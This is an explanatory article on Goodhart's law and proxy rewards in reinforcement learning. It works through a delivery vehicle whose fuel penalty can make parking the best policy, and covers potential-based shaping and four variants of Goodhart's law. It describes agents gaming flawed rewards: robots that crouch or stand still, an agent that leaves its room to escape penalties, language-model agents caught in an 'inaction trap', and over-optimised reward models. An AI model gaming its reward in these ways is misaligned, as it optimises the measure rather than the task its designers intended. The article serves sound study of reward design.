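# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives: how a fuel-saving reward term can replace the goal it was meant to serve

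## What a fuel term is and how it can take over

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once people use the measure as a target. It comes from monetary economics and now also describes a common problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. Training may then raise that measure at the expense of what they wanted.

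A fuel term is a part of the reward that penalizes a machine for the fuel, energy or effort it uses to reach a goal. Usually it works as the designer hoped, and the machine reaches the goal on less fuel. Sometimes the machine saves fuel by no longer moving, so it doesn't reach the goal.

### A delivery vehicle

Suppose engineers train a driverless delivery vehicle in a simulator. At each step the software takes in the vehicle's position, speed and surroundings and selects an action, such as how hard to accelerate and which way to steer. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward:

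reward = 100 (only at the step of arrival) − *w* × fuel burnt in that step

The 100 is the goal term, and the penalty for using fuel is the fuel term. The weight *w* sets how much fuel use counts relative to the goal.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. An episode here is one trip, cut off at a time limit if the trip isn't completed. Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a little below one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines the return as the sum over all steps of γ^*t* *R*(*s*, *a*), where *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, an arrival 100 steps away counts for about 37 points instead of 100, while the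 fuel burnt in pulling away from the kerb counts in full.

Discounting can cause unintended behaviour. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that received its task reward only at the end of the episode and penalties throughout. Discounting made late penalties count for less than early ones, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run for the target. Its designers had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

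The engineers' true objective is for the vehicle to deliver parcels to doors at a sensible cost, whether or not any reward expresses this. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues argue that in practice a reward is often better thought of as a proxy than as the objective itself.

The fuel term can also serve as a proxy for good driving, but only among policies that do arrive. Of these, the ones that burn less fuel tend to take shorter routes and avoid circling the block. Across all policies the connection fails, because the vehicle that burns least is the one that never leaves the depot. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with simulated pedestrians in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, where they used energy only to evaluate the results. When they raised the collision penalty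 to an extreme level, energy use fell to the lowest of any setting they tried, with most of the pedestrians standing still.

Even the fuel figure may be an estimate. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) trains a robot with wheels and propellers on a reward much like the vehicle's, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for using electrical energy. The penalty for the wheels depends on the speed the policy commands, so it does not include the current that a stalled wheel draws.

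### Why designers charge for fuel

The most obvious reason to add a fuel term is that high energy use limits what a robot can do. Humanoid robots need far more energy than animals do for similar tasks, and *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences as shorter range, less endurance, smaller payloads and actuators that may overheat.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often switch rapidly between actions. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this speeds up mechanical wear, endangers the hardware and uses more energy. In heating and ventilation, the parts at risk are valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) therefore penalizes its controller for energy use and, separately, for each change of action. One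 version of the action-change penalty grows only logarithmically, so that it doesn't swamp the rest of the reward while the controller is still acting at random.

Penalizing energy use can also produce natural-looking movement without anyone specifying it. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot earns reward for matching a commanded speed and loses reward for using mechanical power, with no instructions about when to lift which foot. The paper describes the power term as "a preference among feasible motions". Designers generally intend the same for a fuel term, which should affect how the machine does the task, not whether it does it. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because enough saved fuel can always offset the reward lost by not arriving.

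An untrained vehicle almost never arrives, so the goal term is nearly always zero. A penalty at every step gives the algorithm something else to learn from. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) shows the benefit in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. With a penalty of one point per step until the car reached the goal, exploration was no longer the main obstacle to learning. That penalty was for time, so it accumulated even when the car stood still. A parked vehicle with its engine off burns no fuel, so a fuel penalty gives it no reason to move.

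The weight is hard to choose. Huang and colleagues point out that testing a single value can take hours or days of training, and that designers who fear disrupting the main task often make the energy penalty too weak to have much effect. Their method instead sets an energy budget and adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while consumption exceeds the budget and lowering it when consumption falls below.

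### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when the Bank asked for an estimate of how the public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct controls on lending in 1971, since it could rely on interest rates instead if demand for money responded to them predictably. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it remained stable for the narrower measure. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the policy change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. Much the same happened in most developed countries, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank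 had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart stated the law as a joke in a footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Strathern was adapting a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which the psychologist Donald Campbell first presented in May 1974, had already warned that social indicators become more open to corruption the more that decisions depend on them.

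Goodhart's law can apply even when the original correlation is real. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still fail, because people can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The link between low fuel use and good driving is also real, but only while the vehicle is driving.

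Karwowski and colleagues apply the law to reinforcement learning. They predict that, during training, optimising the proxy first improves performance on the true objective and then, beyond some point, makes it worse. Optimising past that point is over-optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, usually counted as four, that can produce this kind of failure.

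### Three routes to a parked vehicle

If *w* is high enough, the fuel penalty for the trip exceeds the reward for arriving, so staying in the depot is the best policy for the reward as written. Better training will then only make the vehicle stay there more reliably. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of faulty proxies by Pan and colleagues in which this kind of error is called misweighting, meaning that the reward contains the right terms but weights them incorrectly.

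Discounting can have the same effect even without a badly chosen weight. In the pedestrian model of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a person uses 2.23 + 1.26*v*² joules per second per kilogram at a speed of *v* metres per second. A person therefore uses energy even when standing still, and the speed that uses the least energy over a fixed distance is about 1.33 metres per second. If the reward is just the negative of the energy used, with no bonus for arrival, walking to the goal can still earn more reward than standing still, because the energy penalty ends on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, they found that the best policy was to stand still. Walking uses extra energy right away, and most of the energy it would save comes so much later that discounting makes it count for little.

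Training can also leave the vehicle parked when driving would earn a higher return. Early on, the policy acts almost at random, so the vehicle burns fuel and rarely reaches the door. Moving less therefore gives a higher return, and the algorithm shifts the policy in that direction. Once the vehicle barely moves, it has almost no chance of earning the 100 points that would teach it to drive to the door. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) describes this trap for pedestrians and calls it a local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than similar policies but worse than some very different one. Designers can start with short trips and lengthen them, or reward progress towards the goal. The legged robot that learned to wait had a reward of the second kind, given early in training for any movement in the right direction.

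It can be hard to tell from a robot's behavior whether the reward was bad or training failed to find the best policy for it. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), researchers put a policy trained with an energy weight of 0.5 on AlienGo, a four-legged robot. The robot sank into a crouch, with too little torque in its joints to hold itself up. A smaller robot, the Go1, had walked stably with weights up to 1.0. The crouch might have been the best policy for that reward, training might have got stuck on a worse one, or the policy might have worked in simulation but not on the real robot. If the reward is at fault, the engineers have to change the weight, but if training got stuck, better training may be enough.

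The last way a fuel term can take over requires neither a badly set weight nor a failure to find the goal. Suppose that in the training town, the road out of the depot that uses the least fuel always leads to the customer. A policy that drives to the address and a policy that follows the lowest-fuel road then earn exactly the same return, so training favours neither. In a town where the lowest-fuel road leads to a quarry, the road-following policy will drive there smoothly and economically. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues, in new conditions, something other than what the training reward was rewarding. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the two-part definition that Langosco and colleagues gave in 2022. The policy's behaviour must be better explained as goal-directed than as not, and it must earn a low true reward. Langosco and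 colleagues defined goal-directedness formally but left open how low the reward has to be.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the gap between the true goal and the training objective from the gap between that objective and the system that training produces. An oversized fuel weight is an example of the first gap. A search that stalls in the depot is an example of the second, and the vehicle in the quarry is too, on the most natural reading. Correcting the weight will not necessarily fix the stalled search or the vehicle's behavior.

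### Losing the goal signal

So far, the agent has still been rewarded for arriving. The signal for the goal can also disappear, and people mean at least three different things by that.

If the engineers delete the 100 points and continue training, the fuel term becomes the whole reward, and every further update pushes the policy towards burning less fuel. If parking burns none, no policy can score higher than parking, however well the vehicle drove before. Designers more often phase out auxiliary terms and keep the main reward. For example, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) fades out several auxiliary rewards, including one that discourages unnecessary work by the motors, and keeps the basic walking reward throughout.

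Alternatively, training ends and the policy runs unchanged, as is usual for a deployed robot. In Huang and colleagues' system, the simulator supplies the reward and the energy cost during training. The finished policy then goes straight onto the physical robot, where it receives velocity commands and readings from the robot's body. Its parameters no longer change, so the absence of a reward cannot by itself teach it to stand still. The danger is that it meets conditions in which habits from training no longer lead to the goal.

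The last case is a planner, a program that compares possible actions afresh each time it has to choose. In this example, the vehicle has a working fuel gauge but has lost the system that confirms deliveries. If the planner ranks routes by fuel use alone, and staying put counts as a route, it will stay put. If something else restricts it to routes that end at the customer's door, ranking them by fuel use may be sensible.

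That leaves two questions. When does a fuel term take over while the agent is still rewarded for arriving? And under what conditions will saving fuel still get the parcel delivered once the goal signal is gone?

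## A worked example: the weight at which staying parked pays best

We can calculate the fuel weight *w* at which parking becomes the best policy for a simplified delivery vehicle. The vehicle receives *G* = 100 points for arriving after a trip of *n* steps. Each step burns one unit of fuel, which subtracts *w* points. A vehicle that stays in the depot burns no fuel and receives no reward, so its return is 0. For now, we assume that a vehicle that sets out always arrives.

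Without discounting, driving returns 100 − *wn*. The return falls below zero once *w* exceeds 5 on a 20-step trip, or about 1.67 on a 60-step trip. Above those weights, parking gives a higher return than delivering.

Discounting shrinks the reward more than it shrinks the cost. The fuel charges start at once and form a geometric series, *w* + *w*γ + *w*γ² and so on, while the arrival reward comes only after *n* steps:

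return from driving = γ^*n* × *G* − *w*(1 − γ^*n*)/(1 − γ)

Setting this to zero and solving for *w* gives the threshold:

threshold weight = *G* × γ^*n* × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^*n*)

| Trip length | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 5.00 | 4.49 | 2.79 |
| 60 steps | 1.67 | 1.21 | 0.24 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Tripling the length of the trip divides the threshold weight by three without discounting, and by almost twelve with γ = 0.95. A weight that is low enough for short trips can therefore be far too high for long ones. At *w* = 1 and γ = 0.95, a 20-step trip returns about 23 points and a 60-step trip about −14, so the best policy is to make the short trip and stay in the depot for the long one. The cut-off lies between 34 and 35 steps. Engineers who tested only on nearby addresses would find nothing wrong. Some walking robots trained with an energy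 penalty show a comparable cut-off in speed. They walk when commanded to go slowly but stand still when commanded to go fast.

Designers rarely choose the discount factor with fuel in mind. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* notes that its training algorithm needs a factor below one for stability, although a real robot's energy use should count in full whenever it occurs.

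The vehicle gains nothing by leaving the depot later. A delay of *k* steps multiplies the whole return by γ^*k*, so a trip with a positive return is best made at once, and a trip with a negative return stays negative. For the legged robot that learned to wait, the reward came at a fixed time, so leaving late postponed the penalties but not the reward. Its designers argue that a reward given only at the end doesn't compete with the penalties, since a robot that reaches the target in time is then free to reduce them. This is right when comparing policies that reach the target, but it doesn't settle whether to go at all. If the vehicle's 100 points came at a fixed deadline, it would do best to leave *n* steps before it. The same extra discount would then apply to both fuel and reward, so the threshold would be exactly the one in the table.

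### A beginner that rarely arrives

Suppose that the vehicle arrives with probability *p* and burns *n* units of fuel whether or not it arrives. Without discounting, setting out returns 100*p* − *wn* on average. At *w* = 1, a 20-step trip beats staying parked only if the vehicle succeeds more than 20% of the time, and a 60-step trip only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. Failed trips may well burn more fuel than successful ones. If a lost vehicle keeps driving until a time limit of 100 steps, the break-even success rate for the 20-step trip rises to about 56%.

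A skilled driver would earn 80 points on that 20-step trip, so the reward itself is sound. But a beginner that succeeds one time in ten loses 10 points on average each time it sets out, so training pushes it towards parking. Training also pushes it to drive better, and the outcome depends on which push is stronger. Let *q* be the probability that the vehicle sets out. Its expected return is *q*(100*p* − 20). While *p* is below 0.2, lowering *q* raises the return. Raising *p* also raises the return, but only in proportion to *q*, so the pressure to improve weakens as the vehicle sets out less often. This is one way to reach the local optimum that Kwiatkowski and colleagues described for pedestrians.

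The incentive to park is even stronger in some methods for training language-model agents, which run several attempts at the same task and reward each one for how far it beats the average. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and cancels out, so only penalties separate their scores. Among ten failed delivery runs, for example, the one that burnt the least fuel would score best. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the easiest way to avoid penalties is to stop acting, which they call the inaction trap.

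A penalty at every step gives the algorithm frequent feedback, but that feedback isn't necessarily useful. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward of −1 in every state except the goal, which provides constant feedback but no information about where the goal is.

### Taking the goal term away

If the engineers delete the 100 points and keep training, *G* and the threshold are both zero. Every positive weight is then above the threshold, so parking is the best policy.

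When only the fuel term is left, tuning its weight *w* no longer helps. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are best, so a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1,000 have the same best policy. The weight may still affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

Li and Shi ran a comparable experiment with a language model that wrote computer-checked mathematical proofs. They penalized proof steps that produced errors and gave no reward for finishing a proof. Success collapsed to about zero in all three training runs. With three other reward schemes, none of which included a penalty, success stayed well above zero in every run. When they combined the error penalty with credit for progress, two runs collapsed and one reached full success. An agent that does nothing avoids an error penalty, just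 as it avoids a fuel charge.

The result depends on parking using no fuel. Suppose that a refrigerated van burns a quarter of a unit per step while parked, with a time limit of 100 steps and no discounting. Parking then burns 25 units, while a 20-step delivery that ends the episode burns 20. The van's best policy is to drive to the door even though it gets no reward for arriving, just as the pedestrians whose bodies use energy at rest could do better by walking. It would still stay parked if the delivery took 60 steps. Some of the goal signal remains in this example, because the simulator still ends the episode at the customer's door. If the engineers delete that check as well, driving only increases the fuel burned.

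Other fuel terms fail differently. A reward for fuel economy, in kilometres per litre, gets the vehicle moving as long as a parked vehicle scores zero, but it doesn't depend on whether the vehicle reaches its destination. If the streets to the customer allow 8 kilometres per litre and the ring road allows 15, the highest-scoring policy is to drive round the ring road. Cost of transport, the usual efficiency measure in robotics, has the same flaw because it divides the energy used by weight times distance travelled in any direction. A penalty on litres per kilometre is undefined for a parked vehicle, since it divides zero by zero. Adding a small constant to the distance avoids this, but parking then has the lowest penalty again.

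A cap penalizes only fuel use above a set budget. This helps while the goal term is present, because the penalty stops competing with the task once the machine is within budget. The nearest experimental evidence is about abrupt changes of action, not fuel. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a penalty on such changes in a hooking task at weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0, with a total weight of 0.6 on the hooking rewards. When the penalty applied to every change, the policy succeeded only at a weight of 0.02, and even then training became unstable towards the end. When it applied only to changes above a threshold, the policy completed the task at all three weights.

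Once the goal term is gone, parking and any trip within the fuel cap satisfy it equally well. Under a budget of 30 units, a 20-step delivery, a 20-step drive to a quarry and a day in the depot all score 0. Continued training therefore doesn't push a vehicle that already delivers within budget to stop, whereas an ordinary fuel penalty would do so from the next update. But it doesn't keep the vehicle on its route either, so chance changes to the policy could accumulate.

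These calculations don't apply to a policy that runs unchanged after training. If training at *w* = 1 and γ = 0.95 found the best policy, the vehicle will keep making trips of up to 34 steps and staying in the depot when a trip would take longer. The old weight matters a great deal here because only further training can correct its effect on the policy.

Such a policy acts on its inputs, without using the reward. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills* received the position of its target and the time remaining, and its designers moved the trained policy onto the physical robot without further training. When they kept the target always three metres ahead and held the remaining time constant, the robot kept walking, although it had never trained that way. Setting a shorter time made it walk faster.

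### A reward that leaves the best policy alone

The trouble with the fuel term so far is that it can change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward never does. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

This is potential-based shaping, and its best-known motivating case is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded their learner for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows the fix in a small example. Each state nearer the goal has a potential 3 points higher, so a step forward earns 3, a step back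 loses 3, and a full circle adds nothing.

The mistake is still easy to reproduce. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids, with a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. In 20 runs, no agent learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test.

To see why the theorem holds, add up the shaping rewards over three moves, discounting each in the usual way:

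[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over *N* moves, the shaped return is the original return plus γ^*N*Φ(*s*_*N*) − Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so subtracting Φ(*s*₀) changes every policy's return by the same amount. Suppose the process never ends, the potential is bounded, and γ is below one. Then the other term shrinks to zero as *N* grows, and all policies keep their order.

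Klassen's slides reach the same result one decision at a time. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the best return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. Shaping changes it to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) uses the summing argument to extend the result to optimal policies that choose randomly between actions.

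*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the guarantee needs a potential that stays fixed during training. Later work extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time under certain conditions.

### The fuel tank as a potential

The table shows that a fuel penalty makes parking the best policy for a 20-step trip once *w* passes 5, even though the penalty appears to meet the theorem's condition. If the potential is *w* times the amount of fuel in the tank, burning one unit lowers the potential by *w*. Without discounting or refuelling during the trip, the change in potential therefore equals the fuel penalty.

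This happens because the total for an episode that ends still includes Φ(*s*_*N*), the potential of the final state, which depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, shaping gives the ending with no reward the higher total.

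The delivery vehicle example has the same structure. Suppose the vehicle starts with 60 units of fuel and *w* is 6. If it delivers, it ends with 40 units, worth 240 points of potential, plus 100 for arrival, for a total of 340. If it parks, it ends with 60 units, worth 360. Parking scores 20 points more because fuel left in the tank still counts when the episode ends.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops at a time limit. The last move then takes away whatever potential remains. For the vehicle:

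- Delivering returns 100 − 120 for fuel burnt − 240 for fuel left over, which is −260.
- Parking returns 0 − 360 for fuel left over, which is −360.

Delivering now beats parking by exactly 100 points, the value of arrival, at any weight. But a wasteful 30-step route to the same door also returns −260, since it burns 180 points' worth of fuel and leaves another 180 points' worth in the tank. The correction has removed the incentive to save fuel along with the incentive to park. Grześ also shows that in undiscounted tasks the final potential can be any constant, provided it is the same for every ending, so leftover fuel can't earn more in one place than in another.

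With discounting, the tank potential differs from an ordinary fuel penalty even before the end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into the change in potential, Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), and a leftover part, (γ − 1)Φ(*s*′). For the tank, the leftover part is a penalty of (1 − γ)*w* per step on every unit of unburnt fuel. At *w* = 1 and γ = 0.95, a vehicle parked with 60 units loses 3 points a step. If a unit is never burnt, its penalties add up to a discounted total of *w*, the same as the penalty for burning it at the start, so the vehicle doesn't reduce the total by saving fuel. An ordinary discounted fuel penalty doesn't penalize unburnt fuel, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

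Even a correctly built potential guarantees only which policy is best, not that training will find it. In the corrected example, the move that reaches the door scores −146, because it earns 100 points for arrival and loses 246 for the fuel in the tank just before that move. The total return is still right, but an algorithm that estimates long-run returns poorly could have difficulty with that negative score.

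Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured similar side effects. On one of their grids, stepping into lava ended the episode. Because their potentials were negative, setting the final potential to zero gave the agent a bonus for any ending, including lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance and the wider of two fields of view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping, even though lava was never the best choice over a whole episode. On another grid, with the narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with a shortest-path potential never learned, while every run without shaping did. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The leftover per-step part therefore seemed to be the cause, but 2 of 10 runs still failed when the researchers reversed its sign.

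How shaping affects learning depends partly on the algorithm. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that for algorithms that store an estimate of each action's value, shaping leads to the same updates as starting from different estimates. Gupta and colleagues proved that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. So on average, the corrected tank potential would neither push a beginner towards parking, as the ordinary fuel penalty does, nor help the beginner find the door.

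### Why a preference for saving cannot be neutral

The 1999 paper shows that only potential-based terms are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in any environment, so a designer can't get that guarantee from a cleverer term that rewards economy. Jenner and colleagues prove a stronger version for discounted tasks, which holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. An added reward leaves the best policy unchanged for every task only if its total is the same along every endless path from a given starting state. They treat a finished episode as one that stays in its final state forever. Their proof requires that, where a state can lead to two different states, different actions could lead to them.

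A preference for saving fuel has to give different totals to a 20-unit route and a 30-unit route, and there is some task in which that difference changes the decision. Suppose the longer route leads to a customer whose parcel is worth 5 points more. Without discounting, the longer route is better by 5 points until a penalty of 1 point per unit makes the shorter one better by 5.

For a single known task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies, a wider set than potential-based shaping. A fuel charge can also change which policies are best without doing harm. If two routes lead to the same door and there is no discounting, the goal term alone scores them equally, and a small charge only breaks the tie in favour of the shorter one. To keep the charge harmless, its weight has to stay below the threshold for the longest trip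 the vehicle must make. If some customers are 100 steps away, the limit is 1 without discounting and about 0.03 with γ = 0.95. At 0.03, a route that saves ten units of fuel reduces its fuel charges by at most 0.3 points, compared with the 100 points for arriving.

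## Variants of Goodhart's law in learned control

A fuel charge below the threshold for the longest trip is harmless if the engineers know exactly what each trip burns. Usually they have only a meter reading or an estimate, and they infer from a limited set of trips how fuel use relates to good driving. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising such a measure can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, a decision-maker who can't observe the goal keeps only the options that score above a cut-off on the proxy, and raising the cut-off means optimising harder.

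### A noisy fuel meter

Regressional Goodhart arises because choosing the best score also favours lucky errors. Suppose the engineers have trained many versions of the delivery policy, all of which deliver, and want the most economical one. True consumption on a test trip averages 20 units across the versions, with a standard deviation of 2. The meter is right on average, but its random error also has a standard deviation of 2. The meter reads 14 for the best-scoring version, an apparent saving of 6 units compared with the average.

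Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain to expect when the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed:

expected true gain = apparent gain × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 4, so half of the apparent gain should vanish, and the expected consumption of the chosen version is 17 units, not 14. If the engineers average readings from four trips, the error variance falls to 1, and four-fifths of the apparent gain should be real.

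They should still choose the version with the lowest reading, since no other version has a lower expected consumption. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post by Garrabrant that the 2018 paper expands, makes this point. It also recommends estimating the true value of the choice with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first. For the vehicle, this can simply be another test of the chosen version.

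*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law. The meter was an imperfect guide before anyone used it to choose, and it is no worse a guide among the best versions. In the normal model, this holds for the expected gain, because the same fraction of the measured saving is real, on average, at every reading. Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four variants, since it affects every inexact measure.

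Noise of this kind alone can't cause a controller to park the vehicle. Gao and colleagues point out that if noise were the only problem, true performance would always rise with the proxy. When they optimised language models against learned rewards, true performance rose and then fell, so there must have been another cause as well.

### Fuel use near zero

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among policies that complete the delivery, burning less fuel usually means driving better. But if every route to the customer takes at least 12 units of fuel, a vehicle that burns only 3 has stopped on the way.

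Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why extremal Goodhart happens. First, the model of the relationship may be too simple. Engineers who fit a straight line to trips that used 15 to 30 units of fuel will predict that driving is best at zero. Second, the relationship may change at some point, as it does below 12 units, where the vehicle can't arrive. Their own example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

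A strong correlation between a proxy and its goal in past records offers little protection against failure when the proxy is optimised. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model, which occur 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while a flawed reward function gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the usual mix of outputs, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88. However, the rare output has the lowest quality and the highest reward, so a thorough optimiser will produce it every time. A delivery fleet's records could show a similar pattern if its vehicles spent one day in fifty in the depot, saving fuel but delivering nothing.

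*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes a real case in which a programmer was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent went out of bounds, while penalties inside the room were plentiful and the reward was hard to reach. The final policy left the room at once, because a return of zero was better than the expected return from staying.

### Forcing fuel use down

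In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy by means other than improving the goal. Smooth driving lowers fuel use, so a manager who picks the trips with the lowest fuel use will tend to pick smooth ones. But lowering fuel use doesn't necessarily make the driving smooth. If engineers restrict the fuel pump, the vehicle uses less fuel, yet it still brakes late at every junction and now also pulls away too slowly.

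Manheim and Garrabrant also consider acting on a cause shared by the proxy and the goal. Quiet roads, for example, reduce fuel use and make deliveries punctual. If the company moves all its trips to the night, both may improve. Among the night trips, though, the remaining differences in fuel use come from other things, such as tyre pressure and load. Fuel use is then a poor guide to punctuality, and reducing it further may not make deliveries more punctual.

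*Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies causal Goodhart by whether the problem goes away when people only choose among existing cases by their proxy values. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and thought that most AI didn't act in the kind of environment where the problem would arise. Reinforcement learning with a fuel term seems to be a plausible example. Training favours any change that lowers the fuel penalty, through whichever cause is easiest to alter. If the policy also controls the heating or decides how many parcels to load, it can save fuel there without changing how it drives.

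### Exploiting the measurement

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If a company pays a haulier for low fuel use, the haulier can choose the light parcels and leave the heavy ones to competitors, or refuel from a can that the meter doesn't register. Carmakers exploited a measurement in this way when they cheated on emissions tests.

A trained policy can have a similar effect without any second party. The energy penalty for the robot with wheels and propellers left out the current that a stalled wheel draws, so a policy could press a wheel gently against a step with little penalty. Manheim and Garrabrant's category can be stretched to cover this, since it includes agents that respond to an incentive by changing a factor the designer left out. But the policy had no goal before the reward, and it makes as much sense to describe this as the result of training on an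 inaccurate measure of energy use.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the adversarial category a good one, but extremely broad compared with the others and worth subdividing. In a reply there, Manheim argued that all multi-agent failures are fundamentally single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The classification affects the remedy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret, for instance by not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. Designers can't do that with a fuel term, because training adjusts the policy to that term at every step. But they can keep a second meter out of training and use it only to check the result.

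### Why the proxy first helps and then hurts

The four variants don't explain why harm should come late in training, after a period of improvement. *Goodhart Taxonomy* hints at a reason with an example in which a proxy and a goal are correlated, and points are drawn at random but can only fall inside a large circle. Among a few thousand draws, the point with the best proxy score usually has a good goal value too. With enough draws, however, the best-scoring point lies near the circle's furthest point in the proxy direction, where the goal value is only average, because the circle's boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation.

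Karwowski and colleagues developed a geometric account of Goodhart's law for reinforcement learning. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how much discounted time the policy spends taking each action in each state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a policy that keeps a vehicle waiting in the depot forever has an entry of 20 for "in the depot, wait" and zeros everywhere else. A policy's return is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

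Each list is a point in space. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies gives a point on the straight line between their two points, so the possible points fill a solid shape with flat sides. Every corner represents a policy that never acts at random. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, because moving a fixed distance in a given direction always changes the return by the same amount.

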